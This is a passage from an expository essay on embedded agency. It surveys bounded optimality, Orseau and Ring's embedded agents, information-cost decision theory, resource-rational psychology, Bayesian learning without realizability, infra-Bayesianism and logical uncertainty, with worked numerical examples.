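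To show that such programs can be found in simpler cases, Russell and Subramanian analysed a mail sorter. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can choose from several recognition networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the machine knows when the next letter will come, it should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. If instead its score drops by a fixed amount for each second it takes, it should run the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting this time penalty.

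If the arrival time is uncertain, the machine may do better to run several networks one after another and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. A fast network takes one second and is right 40% of the time, and a slow one takes five seconds and is right 80% of the time. The fast network alone sorts 36% of letters correctly, and the slow one alone sorts 40%. Running the fast one and then the slow one sorts 52% correctly, because the machine has a rough answer ready if the slow network doesn't finish.

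Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with forty networks, where networks that ran longer were more accurate. They compared the best single network with the best sequence of networks, which has a quick answer in reserve while slower networks run. Both did best at about six letters a minute, and at that speed the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. When the gaps between letters varied more around the same average, the sequence did as well as before, while the single network did worse. The 7% is an illustration, because the accuracies came from a formula and not from real networks, but the advantage of having a quick answer in reserve should hold more widely.

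They also considered a designer who has to learn the networks and estimate their accuracy. If each learned network is within 2 percentage points of the best network with the same running time, and the accuracy estimates are within 1 point of the true values, the resulting program is very likely to be within 4 points of the best possible.

For richer tasks, the strict definition is hard to use. A slightly faster machine may have a different best program, and a proof about one computer may say nothing about the next. Russell and Subramanian therefore offer a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the program's worst result in environments of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a machine $k$ times as fast. The program $l$ qualifies if there are numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

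$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

In other words, on sufficiently complex problems, speeding the program up by a fixed factor $k$ makes up for any flaw in it. Computer scientists judge ordinary algorithms similarly, by how their running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. The standard means little if $k$ is enormous.

This version gives designers a way to handle unknown deadlines. The designer takes good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and has the machine run them in order. Suppose time runs out after 10 seconds. The program for 16 seconds does at least as well as the program the designer would have built for exactly 10. Running every program up to and including that one takes 31 seconds, or less than 8 on a machine four times as fast. The same argument works for any deadline, so a machine four times as fast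 is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players with unlimited memory know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to betray from the start, because each reasons backwards from the last round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory can sustain an essentially cooperative equilibrium if the number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In the simplest case, the players have too few states to count the rounds, so they can't plan to betray in the last one.

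### An agent that the world computes

In bounded optimality the machine stands apart from the environment, which can't slow it down, rewrite its memory or destroy it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation. Their agent is a pattern of bits inside the world, and the world's own rules determine what the pattern turns into. If $\pi_t$ is the pattern at step $t$, the best agent is

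$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

where $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of patterns no longer than $l$ bits, and

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

$\rho$ gives the probability of each next pattern given the earlier ones, $u$ scores the series of patterns so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Any change the world makes to the agent's bits counts as an observation, and any effect the bits have on their surroundings counts as an action, so the formula has no separate terms for them. It also has no time limit, because the world determines how fast the agent runs. The length limit applies only to the first pattern and represents how much code the programmers are prepared to write.

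Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent is a block of cells, one part of which is its "heart". The agent scores 1 for each step its heart is intact and 0 once it is broken. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can break it. The best agent is the initial block of cells whose heart survives longest on average, perhaps because it detects and avoids gliders. AIXI, by contrast, can't represent the possibility that something in the world will destroy it.

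The definition also avoids the puzzles of self-reference, because it scores each pattern by what happens to it. The best agent therefore reasons about itself only as much as is useful in its world. A designer trying to build such an agent may not avoid these puzzles so easily. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports a result by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who studied self-modifying agents that treat their future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naively designed agent can put off an important task forever, because at each step it can prove that a later version will do it.

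Lewandowski and colleagues likewise have the world run the agent, but they also measure the complexity of the agent's behaviour by the length of programs that run on the world. Their theory therefore needs no computer outside the world.

The difficult part of Orseau and Ring's formula is $\rho$, which stands for the universe or a designer's best guess about it. They admit that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework assumes nothing about what the agent observes, so it offers no way to work out $\rho$.

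### Who chooses the program?

Demski and Garrabrant have a more basic objection to this approach. Orseau and Ring define the agent's intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer, who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it, but embedded agents can't step outside the universe to think about how to think. Demski and Garrabrant direct this objection at Orseau and Ring, but it applies equally to bounded optimality, in which somebody has to pick the best of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs.

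A defender can reply that the definitions set a standard and don't describe a procedure. Engineers can compare two mail sorters by running both, without finding the best one. Demski and Garrabrant defend their own abstract models similarly. The designer also doesn't have to be outside the environment. Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are part of it, so the environment produces the agent through them.

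The reply works for tasks that the designer understands much better than the agent needs to, such as sorting mail, where the designer can know how letters arrive. It is weaker when the agent has to cope with an unfamiliar world, because the designer must then assign probabilities to worlds too large to model, which is the same problem the agent faces. Once we have said which worlds matter, we can use bounded optimality to judge whether one program reasons better than another, but it doesn't give an agent already in the world a way to decide what to believe or which new possibilities to consider.

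Learning makes the designer's task even harder. Russell and Subramanian note that a learning program that is too small may have no stable best form. It then has to adapt to the near future and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete, as the robot with three bits of memory did when it relearned the busy aisle every season.

### A charge for departing from habit

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, leave programs out of the theory altogether. Their agent has a default policy $p_0$, the probabilities with which it would act if it didn't think. Thinking changes these probabilities to $p$, and the agent pays for the change, just as the agents in rational inattention pay for information. It maximises

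$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{D}{\beta}, \qquad \text{where } D = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\ln\frac{p}{p_0}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average when the agent follows the new policy, so the first term is its expected utility. $D$ is the amount of information, in nats, that separates the new policy from the default, and the agent pays a price of $1/\beta$ for each nat. The best policy is

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\, e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

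If $\beta$ is zero, the agent follows its default, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, it always takes the best action.

Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the default is to toss a coin. At $\beta = 1$, the agent chooses the better action 73% of the time, for an expected value of 0.73. Subtracting a penalty of 0.11 for departing from its default leaves 0.62. Always choosing the better action would leave it with 0.31, less than the 0.5 it would get from tossing the coin. At $\beta = 3$, thinking is penalised less, and the agent chooses the better action 95% of the time.

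The default matters as much as $\beta$. If the default is to take the better action only 1% of the time, then at $\beta = 3$ the agent still takes it only 17% of the time. The way the agent lists its options can also affect its choice. If the worse action appears twice under different names, and the default gives all three entries equal probability, then at $\beta = 1$ the agent chooses the better action 58% of the time instead of 73%, although nothing in the world has changed. Dividing the worse action's original share between its two names restores the 73%, but the theory doesn't determine which default is right.

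Ortega and Braun derive the form of the penalty for computation from three simple assumptions. They assume that the penalty for narrowing down the possibilities depends only on their probabilities, that the penalties for successive steps add up, and that reaching a less probable result carries a larger penalty. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. They compare narrowing down the possibilities to pushing a gas molecule into one part of a box, which takes more work the smaller that part is.

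They also connect $\beta$ with a simple search, in which the agent draws actions at random from its default and keeps the best so far. With two equally likely actions, it finds the better one within two draws 75% of the time and within four draws 94%. These figures are close to the 73% and 95% above, and in general $\beta$ plays a role like the number of draws. This suggests a way out of the regress. The agent searches until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits, and an outside observer can describe the result with the formula.

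Somebody may still have to decide how many draws to allow. In one example, the agent draws balls numbered from 1 to 10 and keeps the highest number. If each draw subtracts 0.02 from its score, it should stop after about 35 draws, but working that out requires knowing how common each number is.

The main weakness of Ortega and Braun's theory is that information is a poor measure of computation. If an agent must turn left when the smallest prime factor of a certain thousand-digit number ends in 3, and right otherwise, it needs at most one bit to choose but might have to calculate for years. Typing in a twenty-digit door code from a note takes seconds, though it selects one of $10^{20}$ codes, or about 66 bits. The theory fits search by trial and error better than it fits calculation, and Ortega and Braun leave the connection between information and running time and memory to future work.

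### Explaining human mistakes

Some psychologists apply bounded optimality to people, treating the brain as the machine. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) addresses the problem that infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour. It narrows them down by assuming that the mind makes good use of limited resources. A researcher specifies the task, the mental operations available and the resources each one uses, then derives the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

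The method can change how we interpret an apparent error, such as the one found in a well-known experiment. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65, although the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the answer.

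On a resource-rational account, people start from the number they have in mind and adjust it in steps. Each step takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so it makes sense to stop early. The two medians are consistent with everyone stopping 64% of the way from their starting number to about 34, the estimate they would all have reached with unlimited time.

Any theory in which people adjust too little would fit those two numbers, so a better test is to vary the penalties for taking time and making errors. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues did this in two experiments in 2018. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, as the theory predicts.

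Critics of the 2020 article objected that suitable constraints could make almost any behaviour look rational. Suppose people give too little weight to the probabilities an experimenter tells them. They may be making the best use of a distorted impression of those probabilities, or poor use of an accurate one, and their choices could be the same either way. A researcher who keeps revising the assumed limits until the model fits will usually find some that work. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people are rational, unless the researcher measured the limits separately or fixed them in advance. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the method is useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational.

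Some errors are also hard to explain this way. When people lift a large box and a small one of equal weight, the small one feels heavier. They expected the large box to be heavier, so if they were compromising between expectation and evidence, it should feel slightly heavier. A shortage of time or attention could explain why people adjust their expectations too little, but it doesn't obviously explain why they adjust them too much.

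## What happens to Bayesian learning when no hypothesis is true?

An agent can use Bayes' rule to decide what to believe if it has a list of hypotheses. Most guarantees for the method also assume realizability, which means that the agent's prior gives the true environment positive probability. The robot at the automatic gate considered only two hypotheses, that the gate opens 90% of the time or 30% of the time. If the gate opens 65% of the time, both are false, and no amount of evidence will lead the robot to the true rate.

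That robot could add 65% to its list. An agent much smaller than its world can't fix its list so easily, because only a tiny fraction of possible worlds have a description that fits in its memory. It also has to work out what a hypothesis predicts in order to test it, so it can't use one that takes more computation than it can do. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) calls this problem irreflexivity. The real world contains the agent itself and often other agents just as complex, so an exact hypothesis about it would be too much for the agent to compute.

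One of Gelb's readers objected that an agent can sometimes learn a rule without being able to compute it. Suppose a machine takes a network of dots and lines and returns the size of either the largest group of dots that are all joined to one another or the largest group with no joins. Both sizes are infeasible to compute for large networks. But the learner can find out which rule the machine follows by submitting a network of 50 dots, all joined to one another, because the answer is 50 under the first rule and 1 under the second. A reply grants the point but calls such cases contrived. It is very implausible that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that includes an exact description of the universe.

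### The guarantee that survives

Even when every hypothesis is false, a Bayesian agent predicts almost as well as the best of them. The usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. If $w(h)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $h$, the agent gives a whole sequence of observations $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{h} w(h)\,h(x) \;\ge\; w(h)\,h(x)$$

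The inequality holds for any single $h$ because the other terms in the sum can't be negative. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

$$-\ln \xi(x) \;\le\; -\ln h(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w(h)}$$

The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $\ln(1/w(h))$, whatever the true environment is. With two hypotheses of equal prior weight, the excess is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, however long the sequence is.

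AIXI's prior includes every computable way of predicting, so AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even in a world that no computer could simulate. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* therefore describes AIXI as assuming that all algorithms are computable, rather than that the world is computable.

The guarantee is weak if even the best hypothesis on the list predicts poorly. But according to *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, when the true source of the data is on the list, however large the list is, a Bayesian agent with the right prior can match any other predictor up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

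### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/3 or that it has probability 2/3. It starts with even odds. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. If $D$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the odds are $2^D$ to 1.

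After 100 tosses, $D$ has a standard deviation of 10, and $2^{10}$ is about 1,000, so the agent typically favours one false hypothesis over the other by about 1,000 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, the typical odds are about $10^{30}$ to 1. But $D$ is a random walk, which returns to zero again and again, so the agent keeps switching for ever between being virtually certain of one hypothesis and virtually certain of the other, though the switches become rarer.

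The log-loss guarantee holds throughout, so the agent is never more than 0.69 nats behind the better of its two hypotheses. But each hypothesis loses 0.752 nats per toss on average, while an agent that knew the coin was fair would lose 0.693. After a million tosses, that difference adds up to about 59,000 nats.

MIRI's list of what can go wrong without realizability starts with endless oscillation, followed by bad calibration. The coin example shows both problems. The agent nearly always gives one side a probability close to 2/3, but that side comes up half the time. The list also includes bad estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes.

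An agent's estimate of an average can be badly wrong even when its predictions are excellent. Suppose an accident happens once in a million trips and destroys a billion points' worth of stock, so the average damage is 1,000 points per trip. A hypothesis that the accident happens once in two million trips has a log loss only about 0.0000002 nats per trip higher than the true rate would give, but it understates the average damage by 500 points per trip. In the earlier tiger game, an agent that overrated its hearing made a bad estimate of a hidden quantity.

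A learner with no true hypothesis can predict well and still be wrong about causes. Suppose a guard always switches on a lamp just before locking the gate. A robot whose hypotheses leave out the guard may conclude that the lamp locks the gate. By watching the lamp, it predicts perfectly when the gate will be locked, but if it unplugs the lamp, the guard will lock the gate anyway.

### Settling on the least wrong hypothesis

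The statistician Robert Berk proved a general theorem about misspecified models in 1966. Under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian agent that sees a series of independent observations ends up putting almost all its probability on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The distance is the extra log loss per observation. For a yes-or-no event with true probability $p$, a hypothesis that gives it probability $q$ has distance

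$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If one hypothesis is closest to the truth, the agent settles on it. If several tie, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's belief ends up somewhere among them. The fair coin is an exact tie, which would be rare in practice, but a near tie can also keep the agent from settling for a long time. If the two hypotheses are 1/3 and 0.65, the second is slightly closer, so the agent will eventually settle on it, but it takes about 3,000 tosses for the steady drift towards 0.65 to outgrow the typical random swing.

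When observations aren't independent, there may be no closest hypothesis at all. Gelb considers an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. The agent gives heads a probability of (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but gets the frequency right. If the coin instead lands in runs that double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. After the run of 16 heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. The forecast keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and each run of mistakes is longer than the last.

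### Why good prediction is not enough

An agent that settles on the closest hypothesis can still act badly. Suppose the robot sees every attempt at the gate, by itself or by other robots, and the gate really opens 65% of the time. The hypothesis that it opens 90% of the time is closer to the truth, at a distance of 0.227, than the hypothesis that it opens 30% of the time, at 0.260. The robot therefore becomes certain of the 90% hypothesis. It chooses the gate because it expects 9 points a trip, but it averages only 6.5, and the long way round is worth 7. If it had believed the 30% hypothesis, it would have taken the long way and earned more.

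Choosing a policy that does well under every hypothesis doesn't solve the problem either. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) gives a counterexample, which we can illustrate with a panel that has two buttons and a light. Pressing the left button loses a point, and pressing the right button loses nothing. After each press the light shows red or green. Under all the agent's hypotheses, the colour is random, with fixed odds for each button. The agent presses left as long as the colours alternate, starting with red, and presses right forever after the first break in the pattern.

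Under every hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, so the agent loses at most about 2.2 points on average. But if the light really alternates, the agent loses a point on every press forever. The essay concedes that the policy is contrived. A Bayesian agent would never choose this policy if it was certain that its presses didn't affect the light and it gave every pattern of colours some probability.

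The essay's next example shows how a Bayesian agent that isn't certain of this can be misled. The agent now also gets reward from green lights. The light spells out a promise in Morse code of a long run of green if the agent keeps pressing left until a certain step. The agent's prior gives very little probability to such a message appearing except in worlds where the promise is true, so the agent obeys. The reward never comes, and a new message follows with an apology and another promise. With a suitable prior, the agent can go on obeying for a substantial part of its life, even though none of its hypotheses allows a mistake to do permanent harm.

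How well AIXI acts without realizability is an open question. MIRI mentions two optimality results for AIXI's actions, and both assume realizability. If the environment is a random draw from AIXI's prior, AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward, which is nearly true by definition. A variant that acts on randomly sampled hypotheses eventually does as well as possible in any environment that a computer with a source of random bits could produce. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI lacks even these guarantees, because no program on its list can generate the agent's actions.

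### Hypotheses about part of the world

A small agent's complete hypotheses are almost certain to be false, but a hypothesis about part of the world can be true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Vanessa and Diffractor) built a theory on this in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Their example is a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The agent can learn to predict the zeros even if the remaining bits follow a rule far too complex for it. They found few such guarantees in the existing literature. The best for passive Bayesian prediction was a result by Cosma Shalizi, which requires the world to be ergodic. Roughly, this means that long-run averages settle down, which they don't do in Gelb's doubling sequence.

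An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. "Every other bit is 0" becomes the set of all distributions in which every other bit is certain to be 0 and the remaining bits can behave in any way. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. The robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it can only give a range of possible behaviour for the people in the house.

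Without a single distribution, the agent can't compute a single expected value. It uses the worst one in the set $\Psi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

It then picks the policy whose worst case is best. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

Suppose the robot knows only that the probability of the gate opening is between 0.3 and 0.7. It can buy a ticket for 4 points that pays 10 points if the gate opens, and another for 4 points that pays 10 if the gate stays shut.

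| Choice | Expected result if the gate opens with probability $p$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 |
| Buy "opens" | $10p - 4$ | −1, at $p = 0.3$ |
| Buy "stays shut" | $6 - 10p$ | −1, at $p = 0.7$ |
| Buy one, chosen by a coin toss | 1 | 1 |
| Buy both | 2 | 2 |

If "opens" is the only ticket on sale, the robot refuses it, whereas a Bayesian who settled on a probability of 0.5 would buy it and expect to gain 1 point. If both tickets are on sale, the robot buys both, because the gate can't be both unlikely to open and unlikely to stay shut. If it may buy only one of the two, it should toss a coin to choose, as long as nothing that influences the gate can respond to the toss.

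Refusing bets can protect an agent from a better-informed opponent. In Gelb's example, an excellent predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks Bob one of them, and Bob gains \$1.10 if he answers correctly and loses \$1 if not. Bob thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to whether he will be right, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round on average. But Omega knows how he would answer both questions and picks one he will get wrong if it can. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent that leaves open how Omega chooses will decline the bet. Bob could also protect himself by considering that Omega's choice might depend on his answers, so the example counts against Bayesians whose hypotheses leave out that possibility.

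### Updating a set of distributions

The obvious way to learn from an observation is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. But an agent that does this can end up rejecting its own earlier plan. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. In Copy, it earns 1 point for naming the side it sees and nothing otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns half a point whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". An agent that doesn't randomise has four plans:

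| If it sees heads | If it sees tails | Average in Copy | Average in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin then lands heads. Both environments made this equally likely, so Bayes' rule doesn't eliminate either. Each answer earns 1 point in one environment and nothing in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

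To recover that reason, the agent has to remember what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch adds 0.5 to the plan's average in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. With these amounts included, saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" again has the better worst case, 0.5 compared with 0.25.

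The infra-Bayesian update builds this memory into the belief. Each member of the set consists of a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it gives a reward function $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and let $g$ be the reward that the agent's plan earns in each history. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

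$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big)$$

The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second adds the value of the other histories to the offset. A final step rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every choice, so it can't affect the decision and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. The rule keeps decisions consistent over time, but the agent has to know what it would have done, and earned, in situations that never arose.

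### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

If the agent had only one set and never narrowed it, it would be as cautious after a thousand days as on the first. It learns by considering many partial hypotheses and finding out which are true. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of distributions over what the agent may observe. The hypothesis is true if the environment always stays within these sets. Within them, the environment can change from one step to the next, and it can even respond to the agent's past in order to harm it. Regret over $T$ steps is the shortfall from what a true hypothesis guarantees:

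$$T \cdot \max_{a} \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If the gate opens at least 80% of the time, it also opens at least 30% of the time. An agent with low regret on both hypotheses has to average close to 8 points a trip, because under the stronger one the gate yields at least 8 on average. It can't keep taking the long way round for 7 points, even though the weaker hypothesis implies only that the gate yields at least 3.

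Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for two kinds of problem. In linear bandits, the agent repeatedly picks an action, and a list of $Z$ numbers describes the rule that limits the outcomes. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, had proved a bound proportional to $Z^2\sqrt{T}$, leaving out logarithms and some other features of the problem. The new bound is proportional to $Z\sqrt{T}$. In the other problem, the agent plays $T$ separate episodes of $H$ steps each, in an environment with $S$ visible states and $A$ actions. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most on the order of

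$$\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\,T}$$

The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, so running 100 times as many episodes would have divided the bound on average regret by 4.6. It now divides it by 10. The new bound is still loose for any realistic number of episodes. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, it is about $2{,}000\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guaranteed reward is at most 1 per episode, so the bound is no help until the agent has played about four million episodes.

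Their general method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts don't fit it. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning forever, so the forecasts must come to fit every true hypothesis. If there are finitely many hypotheses, the total error is at most a logarithm of their number plus a constant, which is similar to the guarantee for a Bayesian mixture.

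The market has one more bettor, which profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose a machine pays 0.8 on average, so the hypothesis that it pays at least 0.7 is true. A forecast of 0.9 fits that hypothesis, so without the extra bettor the market could keep forecasting 0.9 indefinitely.

### Objections

The most common complaint is that the agent is too pessimistic. In one of Aryal and colleagues' tests, it has to choose between a machine that pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another that pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It always plays the second, even if the first keeps paying more. This makes sense if an opponent resets the odds before every play, because the opponent may be using the first machine's payouts to lure the agent into a worse bet, but if there is no opponent, the agent needlessly gives up winnings.

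Another test measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution. One machine gave 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the better machine also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe suffered this loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was about 40 points, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. The reported losses imply that avoiding the better machine is the right policy only if the chance of a trap is above about 4%. Both kinds of agent had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment tests the effect of a bad prior, not of a missing hypothesis.

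Defenders reply that the agent is pessimistic only about what it hasn't learned. It soon notices that the chairs in the room don't break, and adopts a hypothesis in which Murphy can't break them. This is a good reply if the agent's list includes a useful hypothesis of this kind. But some possibilities stay open however much the agent observes. If it can't rule out that a meteor will destroy the city tomorrow, and doesn't assign this a probability, its worst case always includes the meteor. It should then spend today on things that are worthwhile even if the city is destroyed, such as saying goodbye. Giving the meteor a small probability would avoid this, but then the agent needs a prior after all.

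The choice of sets matters in the same way. If the robot narrows the gate's range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.55, it accepts the ticket it refused before. If it widens the range to 0–1, even the best single ticket has no guaranteed payout. Kosoy's approach allows an ordinary prior over partial hypotheses, for instance by replacing each complex, complete hypothesis with a simpler, vaguer one that the agent can handle. Realizability survives in a weaker form, since the list must still include a true hypothesis that is specific enough to be useful. "Anything can happen" is always true but too vague to help the agent choose a route. A small agent can much more plausibly meet this weaker condition than have the whole truth on its list, and I think this is the theory's main achievement.

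Computation remains a serious problem. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for episodes isn't efficient, and they leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve a similar bound. Aryal and colleagues' program, which they describe as the first proof of concept, handles only small problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Infra-Bayesianism therefore hasn't yet produced an agent for a large world. This isn't a reason to prefer Bayesian theory, because exact Bayesian planning is usually intractable too.

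*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees "pretty weak" in 2023, but allowed that the theory might be a step forward. One gap it identified is traps, which are mistakes that can't be undone. If one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, an agent can't test the doors without risking permanent loss. Neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what an agent should do in such cases. The 2025 bounds for episodes avoid the problem because the agent starts afresh after each episode.

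### Putting the agent back in the world

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy proposed in 2021, is one approach to naturalized induction, which means learning a model in which the agent is an ordinary part of the world. She explained it to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). A hypothesis in this theory covers both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, and it can leave much of either unspecified. The agent uses the hypothesis to work out which programs the physical world is running, and it looks for itself among them. Its goals also have to be about which programs run and what they output. With such goals, worst-case reasoning makes the agent act as if no event could have negative value, which is known as the monotonicity principle. The agent assumes that every terrible experience is already taking place somewhere it hasn't looked,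 and in this theory a second copy of the same experience makes nothing worse. Kosoy considers this a serious problem and has explored ways to avoid it. The theory also needs agents that can be unsure what a program will output before they have run it, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow.

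## How can an agent hold beliefs about consequences it has not computed?

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what a known program will output. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows everything its beliefs imply. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of B as well, even before computing any digits.

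*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer program to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose we know what program a computer is running but not what it will output. We may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see, so we have to go and look. Or we may know the input but not have worked out the output, which we can do just by thinking. The second kind is logical uncertainty, and even an agent that knew the exact laws of its world would have a great deal of it.

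Some beliefs about uncomputed facts are better than others. If nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of pi, a sensible reasoner gives probability 1/10 to the claim that the $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$th digit is a 7. Being almost sure, for no reason, that it is a 9 would be a mistake. But because the digit is fixed, standard probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1.

### Why updating on proofs fails

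No computable prior over all the ways that sentences of arithmetic could be true or false, including impossible ones, fits all the theorems. An agent therefore can't solve the problem by starting with such a prior and applying Bayes' rule each time a new proof arrives.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable probability distribution gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If one did, a program could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and list either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that keeps the joint probability of the list above zero. The list would settle every question in arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

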